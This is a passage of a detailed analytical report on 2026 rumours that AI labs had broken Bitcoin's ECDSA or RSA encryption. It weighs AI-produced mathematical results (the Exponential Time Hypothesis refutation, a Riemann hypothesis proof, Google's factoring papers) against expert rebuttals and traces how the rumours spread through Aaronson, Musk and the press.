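Lindell also argued that an AI that proves hard theorems has not shown that it can solve the particular problem behind ECDSA. The October release gives this some support. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model, which produced results on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Those rates probably overstate the chance of a break, because a mathematician can settle a conjecture by either proving or refuting it, while someone looking for a fast attack on secp256k1 can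 succeed only if one exists, and it may not.

The low cost of the results lends some support to Drake's warning. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. At that price, a laboratory, or a thief with access to a similar model, could try thousands of approaches to a single problem, and one failed attempt would be little evidence that the others would fail.

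Guillemet answered on 9 October. iProUP's *Experto en seguridad cripto pone en duda un ataque de IA* (2026) reports that he saw no evidence that anyone could break the signatures in the coming months, and that he distinguished a theoretical improvement from a working method. His example was OpenAI's new algorithm for multiplying whole numbers. The previous best method took about n log n steps for n-digit numbers, and the new one lowers the exponent of log n by 2^-182. Aaronson writes the new running time as n times (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's".

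Guillemet was right about this example. For n = 256, the formula gives a saving of about three parts in 10^55, before counting any overheads. Faster multiplication would in any case speed up each step of a collision search without reducing the number of steps, which is 2^128. But Drake's argument was about how quickly AI was producing new mathematics, and showing that one result is harmless does not answer it. A stronger reply would have explained why progress on other problems should not carry over to this one.

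iProUP also has Guillemet warning that a collapse of public-key cryptography would hit banks, communications and critical infrastructure around the world. It probably would, but that has no bearing on how likely the collapse is. Nor would everyone suffer equally. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment and issue new keys, while a confirmed Bitcoin theft is normally final.

Drake did not answer these critics point by point, but he explained his reasoning more fully in a later statement, which EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* reported on 2 December. He put the security of current curves at about 128 bits and said that even 100 bits would be beyond a nation state. He said a state might manage an attack at 80 bits, and a large cluster of graphics processors could do so at about 60. By his figures, the break he warned of in October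 would need an algorithm about 2^68 (300 billion billion) times faster than collision search. That gap is huge, but an attack that halved the exponent, as happened with HAWK, would close nearly all of it.

Drake thought "algebraic" cryptography, which includes elliptic curves and lattices, was especially vulnerable to AI. This is reasonable as a general view, since attackers need structure to exploit and designers of hash functions try to leave none. Bitcoin's curve has a symmetry that most curves lack, called the GLV endomorphism, which lets software compute signatures faster. EconoTimes warns that it may increase exposure, but the only known benefit to an attacker so far is a speedup of about 1.7 times, which is less than one bit of security. Drake also ranked RSA ahead of elliptic curves as a likely target. If he is right about the order, RSA's failure might give Bitcoin's users some warning,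 but they can't count on it.

### Disagreement about precautions

Mike Belshe, chief executive of BitGo, which holds digital assets for institutions, rejected the claim about AI but agreed that holders should protect their wallets now because of quantum computers (Singh, 2026, *BitGo CEO Mike Belshe Rejects Claim That AI Can Break Bitcoin*). Hiding a public key behind a hash helps against attackers using either AI or quantum computers, so Belshe and Drake could recommend much the same step for different reasons. Guillemet, too, had been urging a move to post-quantum cryptography since the spring. The reasons still affect the timetable, because holders would have time to test new wallets if the danger were years away but might not if it were months away.

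Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, disagreed with Drake mainly about timing. He took the risk from "AI-accelerated math" seriously and wanted the industry to reduce its dependence on cryptography that AI might weaken. But he did not recommend that anyone "scramble to move their funds", and said that botched migrations had cost him more than hacks had. (He was also impatient with how others handled such warnings: on 2 December, by the timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, he criticised the communications around that week's official alerts.)

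Buterin was weighing the risk of theft against the risk of losing coins in a hurried move. Suppose a hurried move carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the coins, through a mistyped address, a lost recovery phrase or a fake wallet app. Hurrying makes sense only if it lowers the chance of theft by more than that, compared with moving calmly later. In October, nobody knew the chance of theft. For a small holder, it must be well below the chance that someone breaks Bitcoin's cryptography, because a thief who needs a week for each key has richer targets, such as an exchange with thousands of bitcoin behind one exposed key. An exchange also has staff who can rehearse the move and try it with a small sum first.

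On this reading, the two men disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Drake had asked the biggest holders to act first. EconoTimes quotes him urging the industry to "calmly begin planning for bunker mode", and in December he singled out custodians and people with more than about $10 million or 50 BTC. The 50 BTC figure may come from Nakamoto's coins, since a thief would gain less from a key that guards under 50 BTC than from the key to one of the early mining rewards.

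Their remaining disagreement was mostly about who would find an attack first. Drake said in December that a responsible discoverer could prove a break was possible while keeping the method secret. He also thought that openly available AI models trailed the laboratories' unreleased ones by about nine months. If a laboratory found an attack and announced it promptly, most holders would have time to move their coins, and Buterin's patience would do them little harm. If a thief or a government found one first, holders might not learn of it until coins went missing.

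### A curve announcement that was not an attack

On 16 October Anthropic published research on elliptic curves that some people wrongly took as support for the warning. Its Claude model had solved a longstanding mystery about how the US government's standard curves were generated in the late 1990s. Bitcoin does not use these curves, and Anthropic wrote that the finding was "not a cryptographic break, new attack, or weakness" in them.

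Five days later, on the podcast *Moonshots*, Alexander Wissner-Gross cited an Anthropic cryptography post, which Stone identifies as this one, as a sign that leading models could "probably achieve astonishing inversion attacks". The post's finding concerned the history of curves other than Bitcoin's. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya imagined someone using AI to empty Nakamoto's wallet, betting on a fall in the price, and then announcing the theft. He thought Bitcoin would eventually go to zero.

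### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI released a result that bore more directly on Lindell's argument. Its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions, each with at most three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition.

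Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. Researchers had found better methods, but the best still took about 1.31^n steps, which is also exponential. Around 2000, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential time is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. The refutation is an algorithm that, for every such c, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, so it solves 3-SAT in subexponential time. This is still a long way from polynomial time, so it leaves open whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick solution (the P versus NP question).

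The proof is sound. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it came with a computer-checked Lean version, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Computer scientists had used the hypothesis, and a stronger version that was disproved along with it, to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. One well-known result held that, if the stronger version was true, no method could find the smallest number of edits needed to turn one long text into another much faster than the standard method does. Such problems may still be hard, but computer scientists can no longer use that argument to show it.

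People had trusted the hypothesis, much as they trusted secp256k1, because capable researchers had looked for a fast method for decades without finding one. After 26 October, that looked like a weaker reason to believe that any problem was hard. The refutation was also closer to what Drake feared than most of the earlier release, because the AI had found an unexpectedly fast algorithm for a problem that experts believed to be hard. Still, only one of many such beliefs had failed, and nobody had shown that the method worked on elliptic curves.

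Any problem whose answers are quick to check, including the recovery of a Bitcoin private key, can be rewritten as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle for a private key is too large to be useful. It needs variables for the intermediate results of the check as well as for the 256 bits of the key. Computing a public key takes up to about 510 point operations, each with roughly ten multiplications of 256-bit numbers, and each multiplication involves some 65,000 products of single bits if done by the method taught in school. That makes n, the number of variables, about 300 million. A more efficient translation would reduce n, but it would still be very large.

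The refutation guarantees only that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Many different rates fit that description:

| If the exponent grew like | Steps when n is 300 million |
|---|---|
| n / log n | about 2^10,700,000 |
| the square root of n | about 2^17,000 |
| the cube root of n | about 2^670 |
| the fourth root of n | about 2^132 |

Collision search needs 2^128 steps, fewer than any of these. A general 3-SAT method would have to be extraordinarily fast to be a better way to attack a Bitcoin key. If one were that fast, bunker mode might not help much, because the hash functions that hide public keys can also be translated into 3-SAT.

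Bitcoin's signatures did not depend on the hypothesis either. It concerned the hardest 3-SAT puzzles, while a signature scheme needs key recovery to be hard for randomly chosen keys, and nobody has proved that the first kind of hardness implies the second. A subexponential algorithm also does not always make an attack practical. For example, the number field sieve factors integers in subexponential time but has not broken RSA-2048.

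The refutation did expose a limit to Bourdon's point about published research. Anthropic's model had found the refutation's core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. For at least those ten days, Anthropic held a major result about the hardness of computation that was unknown to outsiders.

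## 15 to 30 November 2026: how the rumour of a break spread

In mid-November, people began to claim on social media that an AI laboratory was holding back another result, one that broke cryptography in everyday use. Alex Thorn of Galaxy traced the posts by date but could not find a confirmed first-hand witness. 채 (2026) describes his search in *머스크, AI 암호 해독 소문에 “들었다” 했지만 테슬라·스페이스X는 비트코인 안 팔았다*, an article for the Korean news site Wikitree.

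### Four claims in ten days

On 15 November an anonymous account claimed, without offering evidence, that a leading AI laboratory had broken ECDSA. Of the four claims in the chain, only this one was specifically about Bitcoin's signatures.

On 20 November a researcher asked publicly whether Anthropic had attacked Ring-LWE, a lattice problem closely related to the one behind the main US post-quantum standards. The researcher presented this only as a question, but it came closer than any of the confident claims to what Anthropic published ten days later.

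The factoring rumour appeared on 21 November, when someone posted that a laboratory could factor large numbers in polynomial time. The poster had heard this from an acquaintance, who had heard it from an unnamed laboratory insider. There was still no algorithm or factored number to examine.

By 24 November the claim had become "P = NP", but no proof came with it. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose answers it can check in polynomial time. If the two were equal, a computer could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, including factoring, the lattice problems, recovering Bitcoin private keys and reversing a hash function.

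채 passes on an argument that even P = NP would not directly expose Bitcoin keys, because the problem behind ECDSA is not one of the hardest problems in NP, known as "NP-complete" problems. The reasoning is backwards. A problem that is not NP-complete might be solvable in polynomial time even if P and NP differ, and if P = NP, every problem in NP is. The better reason for calm is that a polynomial-time method can still be far too slow to use, like the n^16 example above.

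The research published that week was evidence against P = NP. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the statement that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the result concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that any formula-like recipe of additions and multiplications for the permanent needs more than polynomially many steps, so they set a limit on algorithms and do not provide a new one. On the day that "P = NP" was going round, Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point because of the new proofs. Somebody may have misread "VP ≠ VNP" and passed it on, but this is a guess.

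The four posts did not corroborate one another. Neither a fast factoring method nor an attack on Ring-LWE would by itself give anyone a Bitcoin key. Only P = NP would imply the other three claims, and it was the least likely to be true. The posts shared the idea that a laboratory was hiding something, which could have come from bad retellings of a single real secret.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

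The Ring-LWE question appeared on the same day that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the hypothesis Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

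The form of the hypothesis that Aaronson calls the easiest to understand is about how closely the number of primes up to n follows a simple estimate. The estimate treats each whole number x above 1 as if it had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and adds up the chances for every number up to n. If the hypothesis is true, the real count never differs from this total by much more than the square root of n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the real count is 78,498. The difference is 129, while the square root of n is 1,000.

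RSA keys are made from primes, so the connection with encryption seemed obvious. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review counted the proof and the factoring of RSA-896 among the recent results that gave the rumours some credibility. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) sets out the less direct argument that encryption relies on problems nobody has proved hard, which is more worrying once an AI has settled a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years.

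The proof deserved this attention as evidence about what AI can do, but the theorem doesn't help a thief. It gives the number of primes in a range, not which of them divides a particular number. For example, knowing that there are 25 primes below 100 doesn't tell anyone which two multiply to 4,087 (61 and 67). The two primes in an RSA-2048 key normally have 1,024 bits each, and there are more than 10^305 primes of that length.

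If some factoring program had relied on the Riemann hypothesis, an attacker could have run it years ago without waiting for a proof, and checked the answer by multiplying the factors together. Proving the hypothesis would change what mathematicians can guarantee about the program, but would not make it run faster. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft tracker of the rumours, likewise says that in factoring, results of this kind have mainly helped mathematicians prove how fast existing methods run. Google's factoring papers of that month, which also fed the rumours, did this for the number field sieve. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's weaker result from October, which had been public for more than six weeks, already had most of the consequences for number theory.

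The connection with Bitcoin is weaker still, because a Bitcoin key contains no secret prime. The definition of secp256k1 uses two large primes, the modulus p and the number of points on the curve, but both are public and every user shares them. Helmut Hasse proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves of this kind in the 1930s. He showed that a curve modulo p has p + 1 points, give or take at most 2√p. The toy curve modulo 17 has 18 points, which is the middle of that range. Knowing how many points a curve has does not reveal how far along the list a public key lies.

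### What Scott Aaronson said, and when

Aaronson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and used to work for OpenAI, became the best-known person to spread the rumour. He had followed the autumn's results closely on his blog, and readers kept asking him what else the laboratories had.

According to Thorn's trace, he said on 24 November that he had heard the rumours and expected big news. He then struck the remark through, which left it legible, and asked readers not to quote it.

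His post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), was mostly about that week's theorems. Towards the end he predicted that AI would also find surprising new algorithms, and that some of them "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". He said he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the laboratories were "sitting on one or more bombshells in that area".

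He immediately added that he was "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were, and would remain so until he saw details or heard directly from someone at a laboratory. He worried that the exact statements had been mangled "in a game of Telephone". He told anyone mainly concerned about their Bitcoin wallet to look elsewhere for rumours about ECDSA, because he had none.

Two days later Aaronson had apparently learned more. *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a telephone conversation, presumably invented, with a "Rich Midwit" of the "Snake-in-the-Grass Financial Newsletter", who interrupts Aaronson's Thanksgiving dinner to ask about RSA but really wants to know which cryptocurrencies to sell. Aaronson says he now has "specific information" about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, and that it "will not lead to imminent danger" for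 any system in use. He had also heard "endless rumors" of results that would be dangerous if real, but had no specific information about those.

He still took the dangerous rumours seriously because many earlier ones about mathematics at the laboratories had turned out to be true, and because he thought it would be "*astonishing* good luck" if the new AI mathematicians found no weakness in any current protocol.

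The track record is evidence, although it consists of theorems rather than attacks. The argument from luck is also sound, but it concerns cryptography as a whole and is much weaker evidence about any one scheme. Suppose 20 schemes were in use and each independently had a 10% chance of being broken. The chance that at least one would be broken is about 88%, but the chance for any particular one, such as Bitcoin's signatures, is still 10%. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Someone could agree with everything Aaronson wrote and still think a break of secp256k1 unlikely.

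On 30 November, in *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) was able to say that he had heard about Anthropic's result on lattice problems, which the company was about to publish. He called it a huge development but no imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer, would be impractically slow even on one, and targets systems that people apparently don't rely on exclusively. He had no specific information about anything the laboratories might have that did threaten current encryption, only rumours "whose chain of custody I can't trace".

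That last remark also limits how much his "multiple reliable sources" can show. Several honest people may have heard the same story from one insider, and a listener who can't trace the story back can't tell whether his sources are independent.

By then Anthropic had briefed many cryptographers, including, according to Aaronson, Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano blockchain. Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having two AI models generate plausible titles until one produced the same hash. He did not break the hash function. A hash conceals its input only if the input is hard to guess, and titles of papers on lattice algorithms are fairly predictable. Bitcoin's public keys are hard to guess because they are computed from random numbers.

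So at least part of the rumour was based on a real secret, and enough people knew it for it to leak. This doesn't show that the anonymous post about ECDSA was right, since the result was about a different kind of cryptography and required a machine that nobody has built.

### Headlines with and without the qualifications

The Defiant published its article three hours after the post of 25 November, under a headline that accurately said Aaronson "qualifies" unverified rumours. Four hours later, BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) opened by saying that Aaronson, "citing multiple sources", had said OpenAI or Anthropic might be able to factor large integers in polynomial time on ordinary computers. This attributed somebody else's claim to Aaronson. His sources had made him certain that something existed, but he had declined to vouch for any particular account of what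 it was. The article later reported Guillemet's doubts.

Larger outlets mostly put the caveats in the text and left them out of the headline; America 2.0 compares the headlines with the articles. On 26 November, *Nature* asked, "Has AI just cracked Internet encryption?", and added that a rumoured "bombshell" had stunned scientists. The article said that the rumours could not be confirmed and that a polynomial-time method may be too slow to matter. *The Guardian*'s headline of 28 November said that, according to experts, laboratories were "sitting on 'bombshell' revelations that could cause global chaos". Its article said that no AI company had made any concrete announcement about encryption.

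Some coverage erred in the other direction. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) appeared on 27 November, the day Aaronson wrote that he was "forced to take such rumors seriously". He had neither confirmed nor rejected them.

Accounts of where the rumour began were also wrong. MIT Technology Review, as Newsroom America summarises it, dated the speculation from Aaronson's post. Mowshowitz wrote on 5 December that much of the early talk looked in hindsight like a misreading of Aaronson. That can explain much of what happened after 25 November, but not the claims about ECDSA and factoring, which came ten and four days before the post, respectively. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the laboratories had unpublished findings besides the lattice papers, and these led to the official warnings of early December.

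채 reports that believers also cited one thread as support for the rumour, and that its author called the circulating posts exaggerated or completely wrong. The thread had actually argued that laboratories should test deployed systems for weaknesses and that the industry should have plans ready.

Aaronson's critics held him responsible for much of this. The *Financial Times* called his post "very annoying", and someone demanded that his university dismiss him. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Ben Recht (2026) described the whole affair as irresponsible rumour-mongering. His main argument was that Shor's algorithm has threatened RSA in theory since 1994, and that people still use RSA 32 years later because useful quantum computers do not exist. This is a fair answer to anyone who panicked about the lattice result, but it does not address the rumours of factoring on ordinary, non-quantum computers.

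Aaronson replied that he had only refused to lie when commenters asked him directly. He compared himself to a man who has heard meowing from a bag and is almost certain there is a cat inside, and who has also heard that the bag contains venomous snakes but can't say whether to believe it. He handled the substance well, because he separated what he knew from what he had heard, and what he was almost certain of turned out to be true. But he had predicted that the story would become garbled, and he still put "virtually certain" and "bombshells" in a sentence that anyone could quote without the next one. If he had written that he expected a theoretical result and knew of no attack on any system in use, he might have been quoted more accurately. He may not have been able to write that until the 27th.

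### Elon Musk's remarks

Elon Musk gave the rumour its largest audience. In a seven-word reply on X, he said he had heard "from a few people" that a laboratory had cracked RSA-2048 (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Says He's Heard an AI Lab May Have Cracked*). He offered no evidence and named nobody.

Reports differ on when Musk made the remark. 채 gives 30 November, a Monday, but Dellinger's *Elon Musk Says Bitcoin Is Safe* (2026) places it "over the weekend". X encodes the time of posting in the number in a post's address, and the number for this post gives 17:40 UTC on Sunday 29 November. That was 12:40 on Sunday in New York and 02:40 on Monday in Seoul, so 채's date is correct in Korean time. The News International's *Elon Musk weighs in on rumors of AI lab breaking RSA-2048 encryption* (2026) went online in Pakistan at 01:35 on Monday, New York time, which also rules out a post made during the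 day on Monday in the United States.

That Sunday the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) put up a bare website promising a statement. *21 Top Cryptographers Form Review Group* (Faisal, 2026) lists Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green among its 21 members, and notes that the site named no broken system and did not link the group to any laboratory's discovery. Some members seem likely to have known about the lattice result already, since Musk's remark is unlikely to have brought 21 well-known cryptographers together within hours. Ehsan's article nevertheless presents the group as part of a scramble that Musk set off. Musk's remark and the website appeared on the same day, which must have looked like confirmation to an anxious reader. Stephen Weis, the Anthropic researcher who had factored RSA-896, had to explain that the group was independent and that his own post about it was not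 an announcement.

By Monday, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim, according to BriefTea's *Musk fuels claim AI lab cracked RSA-2048 encryption*, a short summary of a Reuters report. Such an agency would examine any claim of this kind that had spread so widely, so its review was not evidence that the claim was true.

Musk changed his emphasis on Thursday 3 December. He linked to an official US advisory on moving to post-quantum cryptography and added that "older protocols are no longer secure". Dellinger notes that this went further than the agencies had. About an hour later, judging by the two posts' numbers, Musk wrote, "Ur btc is safe (for now)". He was quoting Grok, his own company's chatbot, whose answer was similar but coarser. At Tesla's shareholder meeting he then called Bitcoin "an excellent design" and guessed that its long-term future was good.

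The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the first remark was about RSA, not Bitcoin's signatures. But Musk gave no reasons for either, and Dellinger had the impression that he was repeating whatever he had heard most recently. Musk also had a financial interest in the answer. 채, citing Decrypt, reports that Tesla and SpaceX together hold about 30,000 BTC, worth roughly $1.8 billion at that week's price. His reassurance is no better as evidence about secp256k1 than the rumour he had repeated four days earlier.

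## Late November 2026: what Ledger's technology chief and Helius's chief executive answered

Guillemet had offered reassurance eight days before Musk did. On 25 November, the day of Aaronson's "bombshells" post, The Defiant reported that he doubted "a complete cryptographic break". By the next day, according to BigGo Finance, he had written on X that he too had heard that several large AI laboratories had broken mainstream encryption. He thought the rumour very likely came from six mathematics papers that Google Research had just released, two of them on factoring, but wrote that the papers "didn't break anything".

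### Which claim each man rejected

Guillemet's two remarks concern the present and don't rule out a future break. The word "complete" leaves room for a partial weakness, and "didn't break anything" refers to six papers, not to everything the laboratories might have been withholding. In October he had told readers that talk of an AI attack on Bitcoin was premature, iProUP reported. He had also been urging the industry since the spring to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which suggests he thought the existing signatures could eventually fail.

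Mumtaz also rejected the rumour that a laboratory had found a way to break Bitcoin's cryptography. Coverage of that week gives Guillemet's reasons but not Mumtaz's, and it doesn't show how soon Mumtaz thought a break might come.

Mumtaz had, though, called quantum computing an existential threat to Bitcoin in CoinDesk's interview *Mert Mumtaz on Why Internet Capital Markets Are "Finally Actually Happening" on Solana*. His June call for aerospace-grade engineering, reported in Bitcoinist's *Helius CEO Says Crypto’s ‘Straw Houses’ Face Collapse*, was about faulty software, not elliptic curves.

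So only Guillemet's reasoning can be tested, and most of it depends on what Google had published.

### The six Google papers

Google uploaded the papers to a public code repository on 25 November, without a press release or blog post. They run to 274 pages, according to 杨's *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (2026). A team of AI agents called Cogentic, built on Google's Gemini 4 model, wrote all six from statements of the problems, without any human mathematician.

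Three of the papers have no bearing on encryption. They deal with approximate equilibria in two-player games, a conjecture about how much two computers must communicate to solve a problem together, and a 1964 puzzle about reconstructing networks from their parts. Another concerns discrete logarithms, though not on elliptic curves. The remaining two are about factoring, and people on social media took them as evidence that AI had cracked RSA.

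BigGo Finance reported that Guillemet read the main factoring paper as a proof of how long the existing number field sieve takes, without the unproven assumptions that mathematicians had previously needed. On this reading, the paper was a theoretical advance and gave nobody a faster method. Checking this reading requires knowing what had been unproven about the algorithm, which people had used for more than thirty years.

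### Estimated and proved running times

The sieve looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. For example, if N is 1,649, dividing 41² by N leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, 114² and 80² must leave the same remainder. Their difference, (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194, is therefore a multiple of 1,649. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

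The remainders 32 and 200 combined easily because their only prime factors are 2 and 5. The number field sieve uses more elaborate algebra to keep its numbers small, but it also needs many numbers that have only small prime factors. Its running time depends mostly on how many candidates it must try to find enough of them.

Mathematicians know how often a random number of a given size splits in this way. The sieve's candidates aren't random, because they come from particular formulas, but the usual estimate of the running time assumes that they split about as often as random numbers would. Nobody has proved this for the standard sieve, so its running time is called "heuristic", though experience supports it, including every recent factoring record. The missing proof doesn't put the factorizations in doubt, because anyone can check them by multiplying the factors together.

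The standard formula for such methods gives the number of steps as roughly

exp( c × (ln N)^α × (ln ln N)^(1 − α) ),

where exp(x) means e^x. The number α matters most. If α is 1, the formula becomes N^c, which is exponential in the length of N. If α is 0, it becomes (ln N)^c, which is polynomial. Values in between are subexponential. For the number field sieve, α is 1/3 and c is the cube root of 64/9, or about 1.92.

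The formula leaves out a correction that shrinks as N grows, so it is more useful for comparing key sizes than for counting steps. Even so, it gives about 2^117 steps for a 2,048-bit number, close to the 112 bits of security that NIST assigns to RSA-2048.

Google's main factoring paper gives a different algorithm from the standard sieve. According to 杨, the algorithm makes random choices that affect its running time but not the correctness of its answer, and it needs no unproven assumption. The best proved bound for this kind of algorithm had stood since 1992, with α = 1/2. Google's bound has α = 1/3, the same as the sieve's, but its c is 105.

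| Method | Status of the running time | Formula | Steps for a 2,048-bit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every possible divisor | proved | √N | about 2^1,024 |
| Randomised method of 1992 | proved | α = 1/2, c = 1 | about 2^146 |
| Number field sieve | estimated | α = 1/3, c ≈ 1.92 | about 2^117 |
| Google's randomised method | proved | α = 1/3, c = 105 | about 2^6,400 |

For an RSA key in common use, the new algorithm's proven limit on running time is far higher than the limit for trying every divisor in turn. The algorithm may run faster than its limit, but there is no evidence that it would compete with the sieve.

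Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, cites an independent audit that found the method would become competitive for numbers of around 60 trillion bits. The formulas give that figure when Google's method is compared with the 1992 method. A number of that length would fill about 7.6 terabytes. Google's method never overtakes the number field sieve, because both have the same α and Google's has the larger c.

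Guillemet's description, at least as BigGo Finance reported it, therefore needs a correction. Google proved a running time in the same class as the sieve's, but for a new and much slower algorithm. The formula for the sieve that people actually use is still an estimate. The correction strengthens his conclusion, because a tight proof about the existing sieve would at least have described a practical attack.

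### A second factoring paper and an earlier rival

Faisal calls the main algorithm deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices. 杨 attributes the deterministic result to a separate 59-page paper, presented as the first subexponential guarantee for factoring without randomness or unproven assumptions.

Whether it was the first depends on what "subexponential" means. On 29 October, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, published a Lean-checked proof that a deterministic algorithm can factor any n-bit number in at most C × 2^(n/k) steps, for every whole number k, where C depends on k. The best earlier exponent was about n/5. Because k can be as large as one likes, the time grows more slowly than any exponential, which is the broad meaning of "subexponential". Google's paper can be first only in a narrower sense, such as a bound of the form above with α below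 1.

Rousseau adapted the counting method from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and wrote up his proof within a day of that refutation. So anyone who said in October that the refutation had no connection with RSA was slightly wrong. But C can grow enormously as k does, and an attacker can't use a bound of this form to work out how long a 2,048-bit key would take to break. By late November, mathematicians had two new guarantees for deterministic factoring, but neither had made any RSA key easier to break.

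### Why RSA keys stay the same length

Standards bodies choose key lengths by estimating how much computation the best known attack would need. For RSA that attack is the number field sieve, and they had always assumed that its heuristic running time was correct. This was more cautious than hoping the sieve would work less well on larger numbers because its candidates stopped behaving like random ones. A proof that this never happens would have confirmed what the standards bodies already assumed.

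Sophie Schmieg reached a similar conclusion about the other theorem in the rumours, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. She wrote in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that its proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography.

A smaller constant in a practical algorithm would have been a serious result, even though the method would still be subexponential with the same α. If somebody found a version of the sieve with c = 1.5 instead of 1.92, the formula's estimate for a 2,048-bit key would fall from 2^117 steps to about 2^91. Owners would then need keys of about 3,700 bits to regain the old margin.

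Earlier that month, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them. Kovacs (2026) reported this on 9 November in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, adding that keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure. The result was a better example of AI eroding RSA than the six papers of 25 November. Guillemet's "didn't break anything" was about those six papers, so the DeepMind result doesn't contradict him, but a reader could easily have taken his words to cover more.

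Guillemet's argument also can't rule out a faster attack on RSA. A proved running time is only an upper bound on how long factoring takes, so it leaves open whether a much faster algorithm exists and whether a laboratory has one. He gave a good reason to stop worrying about Google's papers, but those papers aren't evidence for or against an unpublished algorithm.

### From factoring to Bitcoin's curve

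Factoring methods like the sieve have never worked on curves like Bitcoin's, because attackers have found no useful way to split points on a curve into smaller points. Google's algorithm is in the same class as the sieve and has a far worse guarantee, so it is unlikely to be an exception.

The paper on discrete logarithms addresses a different problem from recovering a Bitcoin private key, although both are discrete logarithm problems. It applies to finite fields of small characteristic. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, and its characteristic is how many 1s it takes to add up to 0. In the fields the paper covers, that number is small and fixed, such as 2 or 3. The coordinates of points on secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve, come from a field whose characteristic is the prime p, which is close to 2^256. The paper's logarithms also involve multiplying field elements, while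 Bitcoin's involve adding points on a curve.

Cryptographers had already abandoned these small-characteristic fields after 2014, when researchers showed that discrete logarithms in them take only quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. That advance also broke elliptic curves with an efficient pairing into such fields, but secp256k1 has no efficient pairing into any field. Both 杨 and Guillemet, in his account in BigGo Finance, treat the new paper as irrelevant to cryptography in use, which is plainly correct for Bitcoin.

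Still, showing that six papers do not affect secp256k1 does not answer the anonymous post of 15 November, which claimed that a laboratory had broken ECDSA. None of Guillemet's reported arguments that week was about elliptic curves. His reply could reassure Bitcoin's users only if the rumour had come from Google's papers, because then showing that the papers were harmless would also refute the rumour.

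The dates count against Guillemet's account, since people were posting both the ECDSA claim and the factoring claim days before the papers appeared. BigGo Finance itself quotes Andrew Curran, who follows the AI industry, as saying that rumours about cryptography at OpenAI and Anthropic had been circulating for about ten days. Word of Google's work might have leaked early. An insider could have told a friend that an AI had "proved a new bound for factoring", and a few retellings might have turned that into a polynomial-time algorithm. But such a leak would explain only the factoring claim, and at least one of the other stories came from Anthropic's lattice result. Guillemet was probably wrong about where most of the rumour came from, although he was right about what the papers contained.

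### What the lack of a demonstration shows

The people who rejected the rumour also argued that nobody had demonstrated a break, and this argument does apply to Bitcoin. Its strength depends on whether a laboratory with a real break would have demonstrated it.

Suppose someone starts with a 1% estimate that a laboratory can recover Bitcoin keys. If a laboratory that could do so had a 90% chance of keeping quiet until the end of November, its silence lowers the estimate only to about 0.9%. If it had a 10% chance of keeping quiet, the estimate falls to about 0.1%. The starting figure is invented, but the comparison shows that silence is strong evidence only about laboratories that would have spoken.

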